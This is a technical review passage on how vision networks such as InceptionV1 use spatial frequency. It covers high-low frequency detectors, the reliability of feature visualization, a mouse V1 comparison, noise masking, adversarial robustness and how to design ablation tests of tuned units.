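The numbers c₁(i) and c₂(i) give each earlier unit's share in the two groups. They cannot be negative and are the same for every detector. The spatial patterns s₁ and s₂ can have either sign and differ between detectors. For a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, s₁ would be positive on the left and negative on the right, and s₂ would be close to its mirror image. The observed patterns were nearly symmetric in this way, so the cancellation in the table above is a fair approximation for these units.

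The arrangement resembles an ordinary edge filter, except that these detectors compare texture rather than brightness on the two sides of a line. Schubert and colleagues point out that the weights in each column often follow a 1-2-1 pattern, as in the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in brightness.

The factorization does not show what the two groups respond to, so the researchers measured their tuning curves. They used single-frequency patterns at various rotations, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, a range of about 3.3 octaves. Orientation had little effect on either group. One group, which the researchers call the HF-factor, responded to high frequencies, and the other, the LF-factor, responded to low ones. Uniform patterns are informative here because nothing cancels within a group, whereas the same measurement on the finished detector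 would give almost nothing.

### What the weights add, and where the analysis is approximate

The weights distinguish between explanations that the tuning curves leave open. The simpler unit above would have no LF-factor among its inputs, and the detectors clearly have one. A unit built from oriented boundary detectors would have a different pattern of weights. The researchers found one earlier unit, conv2d2 181, that already detects contrasts between textures and could have served as such an input. If it had, its weights to one of the detectors should have formed a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they followed the pattern of the HF-factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias. This prediction could have succeeded, so its failure supports the proposed circuit more than another image with a fine side and a coarse side would.

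The analysis is still approximate, because Schubert and colleagues traced connections across more than one layer by removing the nonlinearities in between and multiplying the weights together, keeping positive and negative influences separate. They concede that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but think it gives a reasonable intuition for how the earlier units would influence the later ones. If an earlier unit's output x passes through an intermediate unit, max(0, x − 1), and then a weight of 2, the linearized connection has a strength of 2 for every value of x, but the real influence is zero until x exceeds 1. A large weight in this analysis may therefore belong to a path that photographs seldom activate.

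Even the connection from conv2d2 to mixed3a has two stages of weights, because it passes through a bottleneck that first reduces the layer to a small number of units. The researchers multiplied the two stages together. They note that the bottleneck resembles their factorization and may explain why the two groups separated so cleanly, but they point to similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

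A factorization set to find two factors will always return two, and the article does not report how much of the weights they account for or how much a third would add. A direct test would rebuild each detector from the two factors alone and compare its responses with the real unit's on new photographs. Without this test, the weights support the outline of the circuit well, but they don't show how much of the unit's behaviour the outline explains.

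### Connections to boundary detectors

Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Of the top 20, eight helped detect boundaries of some kind. Others responded to bumps, curves, textures or patterns with a distinct centre.

One of the boundary units, mixed3b 345, receives strong excitation from detectors of a frequency change across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency. Adding the outputs of two detectors with opposite preferences removes the sign of the change, as it does for a pair of opposite rectified filters, so the sum responds to a change of texture in either direction but not to a uniform texture. The unit also takes input from edge, colour-contrast and line-ending detectors, so a frequency change is one of several cues for a boundary. In other units, inhibition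 from the high-low detectors seems to mark places where an object should continue without a break.

Eight in 20 is hard to interpret without knowing how many boundary detectors the whole layer contains. If they made up 40 per cent of mixed3b, a random choice of 20 units would include eight on average. The labels are also a matter of judgement. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which sorts the network's early units into families, calls the families ad hoc and describes many of them as categories of convenience or low confidence.

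A detector with large outgoing weights can influence a boundary unit, but its actual influence also depends on how often and how strongly it responds. The study reports no ablation, so its evidence is stronger for how the detectors compute their responses than for what they contribute.

### How far to trust optimized images

Schubert and colleagues argue that optimized images establish "a causal link", because every pixel that differs from the starting noise was changed to make the unit respond more. This is correct for the optimized image itself, but the same features may not drive the unit in photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the features in optimized images can differ greatly from those that drive the unit in photographs.

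They built a circuit of six units into InceptionV1. One unit is a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that appear during optimization. It lets through the signal from, for example, a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. The output unit behaves like a feather detector on photographs, but its optimized image shows a doughnut. With such circuits throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

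A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters with thresholds too high for any photograph to reach. In one layer of a ResNet-50, these filters made the optimized images of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Schubert and colleagues studied an InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, and for ordinary networks like this one, Geirhos and colleagues propose a different check. They optimized images to activate units in InceptionV1's last layer, where each unit stands for one category, and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different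 categories. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the optimized images scored close to 0, meaning that the activations from an image optimized for "cat" were about as similar to those from a photograph of a pizza as to those from a photograph of a cat.

They also proved that a unit's largest and smallest responses, and the images that produce them, are not enough to predict its response to other images. In general, they are not even enough to predict whether a new response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. For example, subtracting 1.9 from the high-low detector's total before rectification leaves the same best image, with fine stripes on the left and coarse ones on the right, but nearly every photograph that activates the original unit would fail to activate the new one.

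These results weaken the claim of a causal link more than they weaken the study's conclusion. The similarity check used images for last-layer units, which depend on many stages of processing, so it provides little direct evidence about images for mixed3a units, which have only a few layers below them. The proofs concern what can be guaranteed for every function of a given type, and a method without a guarantee may still work well on the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They advise always combining it with other methods, such as dataset examples, although an adversary can manipulate those too.

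Much of the Distill study fits that advice. The optimized images suggested the hypothesis, and the study then tested it by other means, using the weights and the tuning curves of the two factors. The weights are particularly useful against the kind of deception Geirhos and colleagues built. A classifier could probably separate gratings from photographs just as easily, so a similar circuit could fake a tuning curve, but anyone who inspected the unit's inputs could find the extra connections. The advice counts against the diversity argument, however. Images optimized to differ from one another all still drive the unit hard, and they may never include a pattern that produces half the maximum response and is much more common in photographs.

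### Similar units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. Each network had a family of detectors covering all orientations. An AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, also had a few candidates. When they factored the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, they again obtained one high-frequency and one low-frequency group with nearly opposite spatial patterns.

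Finding the same circuit across networks is stronger evidence of a shared feature than finding similar optimized images, because units can produce similar images for different reasons. Entezari and Bair's boundary units in AlexNet add some independent support. But all these networks are convolutional, so the results do not show whether vision transformers learn the same feature.

### A possible counterpart in the mouse

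*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that seem to share the two-part structure. Ding and colleagues recorded V1 activity in awake mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained a digital twin to predict it. They then used the twin to generate, for each neuron, 20 images as different from one another as possible that would still produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's maximum predicted response. This is close to the diversity method in the Distill study, but they could test the images on the real neurons. On average, the images produced 75 per cent of the response to the neuron's single best image, compared with the predicted 85 per cent.

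Many neurons responded when one part of the receptive field contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any crop from a particular texture. About 77 per cent of neurons preferred higher frequencies in the textured part. Two cells that overlap in a microscope image could create a false two-part receptive field, but electrode recordings gave similar results.

The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with gratings and showed the images to the digital twin, but not to the mice. For 99.1 per cent of the model neurons, the best image contained a boundary between two gratings. Three of the four types of image contained one, so about 75 per cent would be expected by chance. For simulated simple cells, the figure was only 17 per cent. The two types in which frequency changed at the boundary accounted for 77.5 per cent of the model neurons' best images, compared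 with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Ding and colleagues write that the structure closely parallels high-low frequency detectors and may be common to biological and artificial vision. In the abstract of an earlier preprint of the same work, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Tran and colleagues made the stronger suggestion that universal visual representations govern both. The published abstract omits this, and the more cautious version fits the evidence better because the mouse neurons differ from high-low frequency detectors in several ways.

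In InceptionV1, both sides of the detector draw on general texture signals, whereas in the mouse one side responds only to a particular pattern in a particular place. The two sides also contribute unequally in the mouse. For the symmetric unit in the table, blanking either half of the best image would halve the response. When Ding and colleagues masked the fixed part of a neuron's best image, the real neurons kept 74 per cent of their response, but when they masked the textured part, they kept only 33 per cent. (The masks left some of the unwanted part visible, so both parts probably matter more than these figures suggest.)

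The evidence that the textured and fixed parts respond in opposite ways to fine and coarse structure is weak. In the digital twin, responses rose with the frequency of natural patterns in the textured part and fell with frequency in the fixed part, but the median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14. Frequency therefore accounted for about 1 or 2 per cent of the variance in a typical neuron's responses.

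The weight factorization also has no biological equivalent yet. Ding and colleagues analysed a wiring map of mouse V1, with 706 connected pairs of neurons, and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation in their preferred images than the neurons that provided their input. But they did not test whether inputs tuned to fine and coarse structure converge on one cell with opposite effects. They could not have settled this with that map, because the pairs included only excitatory neurons and the proposed circuit also needs inhibition.

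## Interventions on frequency use and on tuned units

Tuning curves and incoming weights describe what makes a unit respond. To find out what a network's decisions depend on, an experimenter has to change the images or the network and measure the effect on the output. Some experimenters add noise to one frequency band of the test image, or search for the pattern that most disrupts the output. Others change the training images or silence units in the trained network.

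The results may not agree with a grating survey, even for the same kind of network, because a survey measures which frequencies units prefer, while these interventions measure which frequencies disrupt decisions. Kong and colleagues found that units in adversarially trained ResNets tended to prefer coarser gratings than units in ordinary ones. In the noise experiments described next, however, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 vulnerable over a wider range of frequencies.

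### Noise in one frequency band

Critical band masking measures how much noise an observer can tolerate in each band of frequencies. Fletcher developed it to study hearing, and vision scientists later used it to show that people recognize letters through a single narrow band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues applied it to photographs in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They converted images from 16 everyday categories to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20 per cent and added noise at one of four strengths. The noise occupied one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.

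Fourteen people and 76 trained networks named the objects. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, then fitted a Gaussian curve to the resulting sensitivities. They call this curve the observer's channel. It describes the whole observer's decisions and is unrelated to the channels of a convolutional layer.

The human curve was one octave wide and centred on 39.6 cycles per image, so it ran from 28 to 56 cycles. The networks' curves were between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. The fitted curve for an ordinary ResNet-50 was centred on 39.3 cycles, almost the same as the human curve, but was about four octaves wide. Noise at 14 cycles per image would therefore disrupt the network's decisions but hardly affect a person's.

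These figures are less precise than they look. Each threshold could take only five values, and each observer saw about 30 images for each combination of noise strength and band. In the supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, networks as different as ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Darknet-53 have identical fitted curves. The human curve is close to zero in five of the seven bands, so its width depends on the other two. A Gaussian 0.8 or 1.3 octaves wide would fit those two points almost as well, and averaging the fits for individual people gives a width of 1.43 octaves. But the gap between people and the ResNet-50 is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

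Noise masking measures how sensitive a network is to a band, which can differ from how much the network uses the information in it. Suppose a network gives equal weight to evidence from a coarse band and a fine band, but only the coarse band differs between the categories. Adding the same amount of noise to either band would reduce accuracy equally, but removing the fine band would not reduce it at all. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise to a band and filtering it out give different results in people, and they left the comparison for networks to later work.

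### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

Across the networks, narrower channels were associated with greater shape bias, the preference for outline over texture. Width alone explained 29 per cent of the variance, and width, centre and height together explained 51 per cent. How to interpret shape bias is disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one kind of visual feature at a time and concludes that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture but are highly sensitive to local shape. Suppressing a cue shows how much the network loses without it, which is closer to a measure of reliance than testing which cue the network follows when outline and texture conflict.

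The adversarially trained networks were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of that training, so the widening of their channels can be attributed to it. It is less clear whether the widening is related to their robustness. In the main analysis, width correlated with accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. With a more usual limit of 4/255, less than a sixth as large, the correlation was no longer significant. The researchers think the weaker attack left too little difference between the networks.

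It is also somewhat unclear which networks contributed to this result. According to the supplement, three of the most strongly trained versions scored below 50 per cent on the grey, low-contrast images even without noise, so the method could not produce thresholds for them. Yet the main paper lists one of these three as the network with the widest channel. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which used its own modified version of the critical band test, cautions against relying too heavily on measures of bias without comprehensive validation.

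### Reading reliance from adversarial perturbations

Shao, Ren and colleagues used a different measure of reliance in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They searched for small changes to each image that would make a network misclassify it, kept the successful ones and calculated how their power was distributed across spatial frequencies. Because the changes must be small, their power should be concentrated at the frequencies to which the network's decision is most sensitive.

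If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the most damaging change of a given total energy has the same pattern as the weights, so its power at frequency f is proportional to |W(f)|², where W is the Fourier transform of the classifier's weights. Band-limited noise would also disturb the score in proportion to these weights. In a deep network, the two methods can give different results because the first uses the worst pattern and the second uses random patterns. Neither method measures the tuning of any unit, and Shao and colleagues did not show their networks gratings.

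The networks came from an earlier study of "neural guidance", in which researchers trained networks to classify images while also matching their second-to-last layer to human brain scans. Seven networks were each matched to one of seven successive areas of the visual system, from V1 to a high-level area called TO. The four controls were an unguided baseline, a network matched to random signals, and two networks matched to brain responses from the wrong images. Guidance by higher areas had produced greater adversarial robustness.

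Shao and colleagues measured how the share of perturbation power in each band differed from the baseline, and compared this with the change in robustness:

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The 28–56 band is the one people depend on in the noise experiment. Ranking the networks by reliance on this band gave almost the same order as ranking them by robustness (rank correlation 0.98). The comparison involved eleven networks, but the baseline served as the reference, and the published p-values match a calculation with ten points.

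There are two reasons not to treat these correlations as separate causes. First, robustness increased along the sequence of brain areas, so any property that changed steadily along it would correlate with robustness. Second, the shares must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a network's perturbations have 30 units of power in the 28–56 band, 50 in the 56–112 band and 20 elsewhere. If training halves the power in the finest band and changes nothing else, the share in the 28–56 band rises from 30 to 40 per cent. This effect could explain part of the correlation that attracted the researchers' attention, but not all of it, because it would also raise the share between 7 and 14 cycles, which was lower in the more robust networks.

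### Training networks towards chosen frequencies

To test whether reliance on these bands causes robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour them. They used phase scrambling, which disrupts the arrangement of an image's components without changing their strength. Each component of an image has an amplitude A and a phase φ. The researchers kept the amplitude and replaced the phase with

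φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)]

where φᵣ is a random phase. The mask M varies with frequency. Where M is 1, the original phase remains, and where M is 0, the random phase replaces it. With M at 0.5, an original phase of 0 degrees and a random phase of 90 degrees would give 45 degrees. Edges and outlines depend on how the phases of different components line up, so they survive only in the bands where M is high.

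The researchers also tried removing the unwanted bands with ordinary filtering, but this shifted reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness. They suggest that filtering makes these bands less available without discouraging the network from using them. Scrambling keeps the bands in the image but makes them much less informative. They still carry some information because scrambling preserves their amplitudes. For example, a category with strong vertical stripes would still have more power at that orientation after scrambling.

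The networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, with five random starts for each condition. In most conditions, scrambling affected 30 per cent of the training images for a weak bias and 50 per cent for a strong one. Two conditions kept the frequencies that a blur would leave, but without blurring the images. One used a fixed blur width of 1.5 pixels, and the other the mixture of widths from Jang and Tong's study. The strong version of the mixture condition changed 80 per cent of the images, so it differed from the other strong conditions in the share of images changed as well as in frequency.

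The researchers attacked the networks at seven strengths, from 1/255 to 7/255, and summarized robustness as the area under the accuracy curve. All test images were ordinary photographs before the attack.

| Phase structure kept in training | Robustness compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles | Lower, especially with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies left by a fixed blur | Similar or slightly higher |
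| Frequencies left by a mixture of blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
| 28–56 cycles in some images, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| All except 28–56 cycles | Lower |
| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The manipulation increased measured reliance on the intended bands. The printed formula for the 28–56 mask has a centre of 4.5 on a scale of log₂ f, which would be 22.6 cycles, but Subramanian and colleagues' 4.5 counts octaves above 1.75 cycles, which gives the intended 39.6. Since reliance rose in the target band, the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

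Training towards 28–56 cycles therefore did not produce the robustness that the correlation of 0.98 might suggest. The loss is unlikely to be a general side effect of training on scrambled images, because the low-frequency conditions used the same procedure without a similar loss. However, the masks kept different amounts of recognizable structure, so the conditions differed in more than frequency.

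Reliance on low frequencies does not seem to be the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, because larger shifts towards low frequencies did not bring correspondingly larger gains. Shao and colleagues compared the guided networks with their two most successful low-frequency conditions, which they retrained using a procedure closer to the guided networks' own. The network trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The network trained with the mixture of blurs shifted up to four times as far, but only matched the robustness of the network guided by LO, an area that responds to objects. The LO-guided network had shifted only minimally towards low frequencies.

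The trained networks also remained much less similar to the brain than the guided ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a result of learning more human-like representations, not the main reason those representations are robust. Two networks can depend on the same band but extract different features from it, such as local texture in one and the outline of an object in the other. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't test it directly. It also leaves open whether changing the tuning of individual units would have a different effect. Shao and colleagues note that they biased whole networks through their training images, whereas individual neurons in the brain have varied tuning.

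### Setting the tuning of the first layer

An experimenter can set unit tuning directly by building the first layer by hand. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) placed a fixed layer of Gabor filters, modelled on V1, in front of a ResNet-18. They compared a version whose filter properties followed the distributions found in monkeys with one whose properties each varied uniformly and independently over the same range. The uniform version was less robust to image corruptions such as noise, scoring 8.72 per cent lower in relative terms.

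This is an intervention on tuning, but it doesn't isolate spatial frequency, because the two versions also differed in how frequency was combined with receptive-field size. The uniform version included high-frequency filters with few cycles and low-frequency filters with many, while the biological version had almost none of either. Both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters, so a preference for low frequencies alone does not explain the result.

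The researchers estimated each group's effect on later layers by multiplying its number of channels by their mean activation and the mean size of their outgoing weights. Groups with the same properties had similar weights in the two versions (r = 0.75), but their estimated effects were uncorrelated (r = 0.18), mainly because the two versions had different numbers of filters in each group.

The estimate cannot replace silencing the units, because it depends on their mean output. A unit that outputs 10 for every image would get a high score even though it distinguishes nothing. A unit that alternates between 0 and 2 would get a lower score, since its mean is 1, but it might distinguish two categories perfectly.

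Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, came closer to the experiment needed to test a frequency explanation. They built a model of V1 from filters at four spatial frequencies and trained a linear classifier on its output to tell faces from other objects. They then removed whole frequency bands from the model and retrained the classifier. Retraining tests whether the remaining filters contain enough information for the task, but it doesn't show how much the original classifier depended on the removed filters.

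Finer filters cover less of the image, so the model needs more of them. Its four frequency groups contain 144, 144, 1,024 and 5,776 filters, from coarsest to finest, so removing the finest group removes 81 per cent of the filters. If accuracy falls more than it does when another group is removed, the cause could be the number of filters removed rather than their tuning.

No published study appears to have silenced the units of a trained image network in groups defined by preferred spatial frequency. The nearest equivalent is the earlier VGG-16 experiment, which first ranked units by the effect of silencing them and then measured their responses to coarse and fine patterns.

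### Does silencing a selective unit matter?

Most ablation studies of image networks have examined class selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one category of object than to others. A unit that responds almost only to buses seems important for recognizing buses, just as a unit with a sharp frequency-tuning peak at 56 cycles seems important for fine detail.

An influential experiment by Morcos and colleagues cast doubt on that inference. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing units selective for one class did not appear to damage overall classification more than removing other units did. The experiment also measured how much accuracy fell as more units were deleted. Networks that had learned general rules tolerated deletion much better than networks that had memorized their training images, as the review *Analyzing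 biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) explains.

Overall accuracy can hide opposite effects on different categories. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), deleting selective units made the network worse at the category they were selective for but better at the others. If silencing a unit causes ten more errors in one category and one fewer in each of ten others, the total doesn't change, even though the unit affects the output. A unit tuned to fine stripes might help the network recognize keyboards but hinder its recognition of smooth objects. An experimenter would need to measure accuracy on each group of images separately before concluding that the unit has no role.

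Redundancy can also weaken the effect of ablating a unit. If a later unit takes the larger of two inputs that carry the same signal, silencing either input changes nothing, but silencing both removes the signal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore adds a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity across the network, rather than relying on single-unit ablation alone. Researchers could use a similar term for spatial-frequency selectivity. Like the phase-scrambling experiments, this would show what a network can learn under a constraint, but finding the role of a particular unit in an existing network would still require ablation.

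It matters whether a network is retrained after ablation, because a retrained network can recover from extensive damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that retraining restored performance to within four percentage points of its original level after about 80 per cent of the filters in two of the most important layers were removed. A frozen network cannot reorganize itself in this way. The recovery therefore shows what other filters can learn to do, but not that the removed filters were unimportant before the damage.

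A readout also doesn't show whether the network relies on the units it picks out. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) note in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that linear classifier probes pick out highly selective units as the most important, and that ablation can test whether the network relies on them.

### What FlyHack adds

Dhawan's *FlyHack* study shows how much an apparently clear ablation result can depend on the details of the test. It examines tuning for motion direction in a model of fly vision, so it is not evidence about spatial frequency in image classifiers, but its methods apply to any attempt to explain a unit through its tuning.

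The test used gratings moving in eight directions. For each of eight types of motion-detecting cell, Dhawan compared the response R to the preferred direction with the response to the opposite, or null, direction:

selectivity = (R(preferred) − R(null)) / (|R(preferred)| + |R(null)|)

A cell type passed if, in the reduced circuit, its selectivity was at least half its value in the full model and its preferred direction had moved by no more than 45 degrees. The circuit met the overall criterion if at least six of the eight types passed. The search began with 21 essential cell types and added others one at a time. In the 25 models where it succeeded within 15 additions, it added a median of seven types.

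The selectivity formula is a ratio, so it does not change when both responses weaken in proportion. A cell that responds with 1.0 to its preferred direction and 0.2 to the opposite one has a selectivity of 0.67. If the reduced circuit lowers these responses to 0.02 and 0.004, the selectivity is still 0.67, although the cell has almost stopped responding. Dhawan therefore examined the six successful circuits among the ten models studied in most detail, adding a requirement that the difference between the two responses be between half and twice its original size. Only two of the six still met the criterion.

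Preferred spatial frequency and bandwidth don't measure how strongly a unit responds. Dividing a unit's whole tuning curve by 100 leaves its peak and half-height points at the same frequencies. Anyone who claims that a small circuit preserves a unit's frequency tuning should therefore report the size of the responses as well as the shape of the curve.

The results also depended on what replaced a silenced component. In another experiment, Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the model's motion output. When he replaced the signals of all connections outside the set with zero, no set of up to 60 connections succeeded in any of the ten models. When he replaced them with their average values for the same video, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets had no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output.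 The average values had supplied information about the video that the circuit was supposed to compute. For his main experiments, Dhawan took the averages from other videos.

He also wrote many of his predictions into the experimental scripts in advance and reported the ones that failed. For example, he predicted that the cell types in the known motion pathway would be enough to meet the tuning criterion in at least seven of the ten detailed models. They were enough in one of those ten, and in four of all 50 models. The pathway still did better than chance, outscoring all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of the 50 models. The low success rate alone might have suggested that the pathway had no special role, and the comparison with random sets might have made it look sufficient if he had not also tested his prediction.

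Even the result of silencing the motion detectors has more than one explanation. These cells provide eight of the 34 inputs to the part of the model that reports motion, so silencing them removes both their direct input to that part and their influence on other cells. Silencing units in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier would create the same problem.

### Testing a spatial-frequency explanation

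Suppose a researcher finds that 50 units in the middle of a network have tuning curves that peak near 56 cycles per image, and proposes that the network uses these units to recognize objects from fine detail. If so, silencing them should reduce accuracy more on images in which only the fine detail is informative than on images in which only the coarse structure is. A fall in accuracy alone would be too weak a test, because silencing any 50 active units might cause one.

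The researcher could prepare both kinds of image by scrambling the phase of the other frequencies, adjusting the two sets so that the intact network is about equally accurate on each. The figures below are invented to show the calculation:

| Units silenced | Accuracy lost, fine detail only | Accuracy lost, coarse structure only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units tuned to fine stripes | 12 points | 4 points |
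| 50 control units | 5 points | 4 points |

The tuned units have an extra effect of 8 points on images with fine detail, compared with 1 point for the controls. This 7-point difference is the evidence for the explanation. Before running the test, the researcher should decide how large the difference must be to support the explanation and which result would count against it.

The control units need to come from the same layer as the tuned units and match them in more than number. In the biological version of Barbulescu and colleagues' network, mean activation fell as preferred frequency rose, so a random set of units might be more active than a set tuned to high frequencies. Matching the groups by the variability of their responses and the size of their outgoing weights would reduce such differences. The researcher should also draw many control groups. With only 20, the tuned group would have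 the largest effect by chance 1 time in 21, or about 5 per cent, which is barely convincing for a single test.

The researcher must also choose a value to replace the unit's response. If that response varies between 4 and 6 for photographs, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have not encountered. Replacing it with the average, 5, removes the variation between images and keeps the usual level. The researcher should compute that average from images outside both test sets and use the same value for both. Separate averages for the fine-detail and coarse images would give later layers information about which kind of image was present, much like the leak in Dhawan's experiment. Repeating the test with zeros, and with the unit's responses to randomly chosen images, would show whether the conclusion depends on the replacement value.

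If the predicted effect is absent, other units may be carrying the same information. The researcher can silence increasingly large groups of fine-tuned units, with matched controls at each size. An effect that appears only when most of them are silent would point to redundancy. The network should stay frozen throughout, because retraining would let other units take over.

Noise masking can help test whether the network relies on these 50 units for fine detail. If they are a main route by which fine detail affects decisions, silencing them should reduce the additional harm caused by noise near 56 cycles, while silencing the control units should not. A general weakening of the network would usually make it more vulnerable to noise, so lower vulnerability in this one band would favor the frequency explanation.

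Finally, the researcher should repeat the procedure in several networks trained from different random starts, selecting the tuned units separately in each. In Dhawan's study, whether the search succeeded in a given model had no detectable relation to the available performance measures. A result from one network would support an explanation of that network, and the other training runs would show how far that explanation generalizes.
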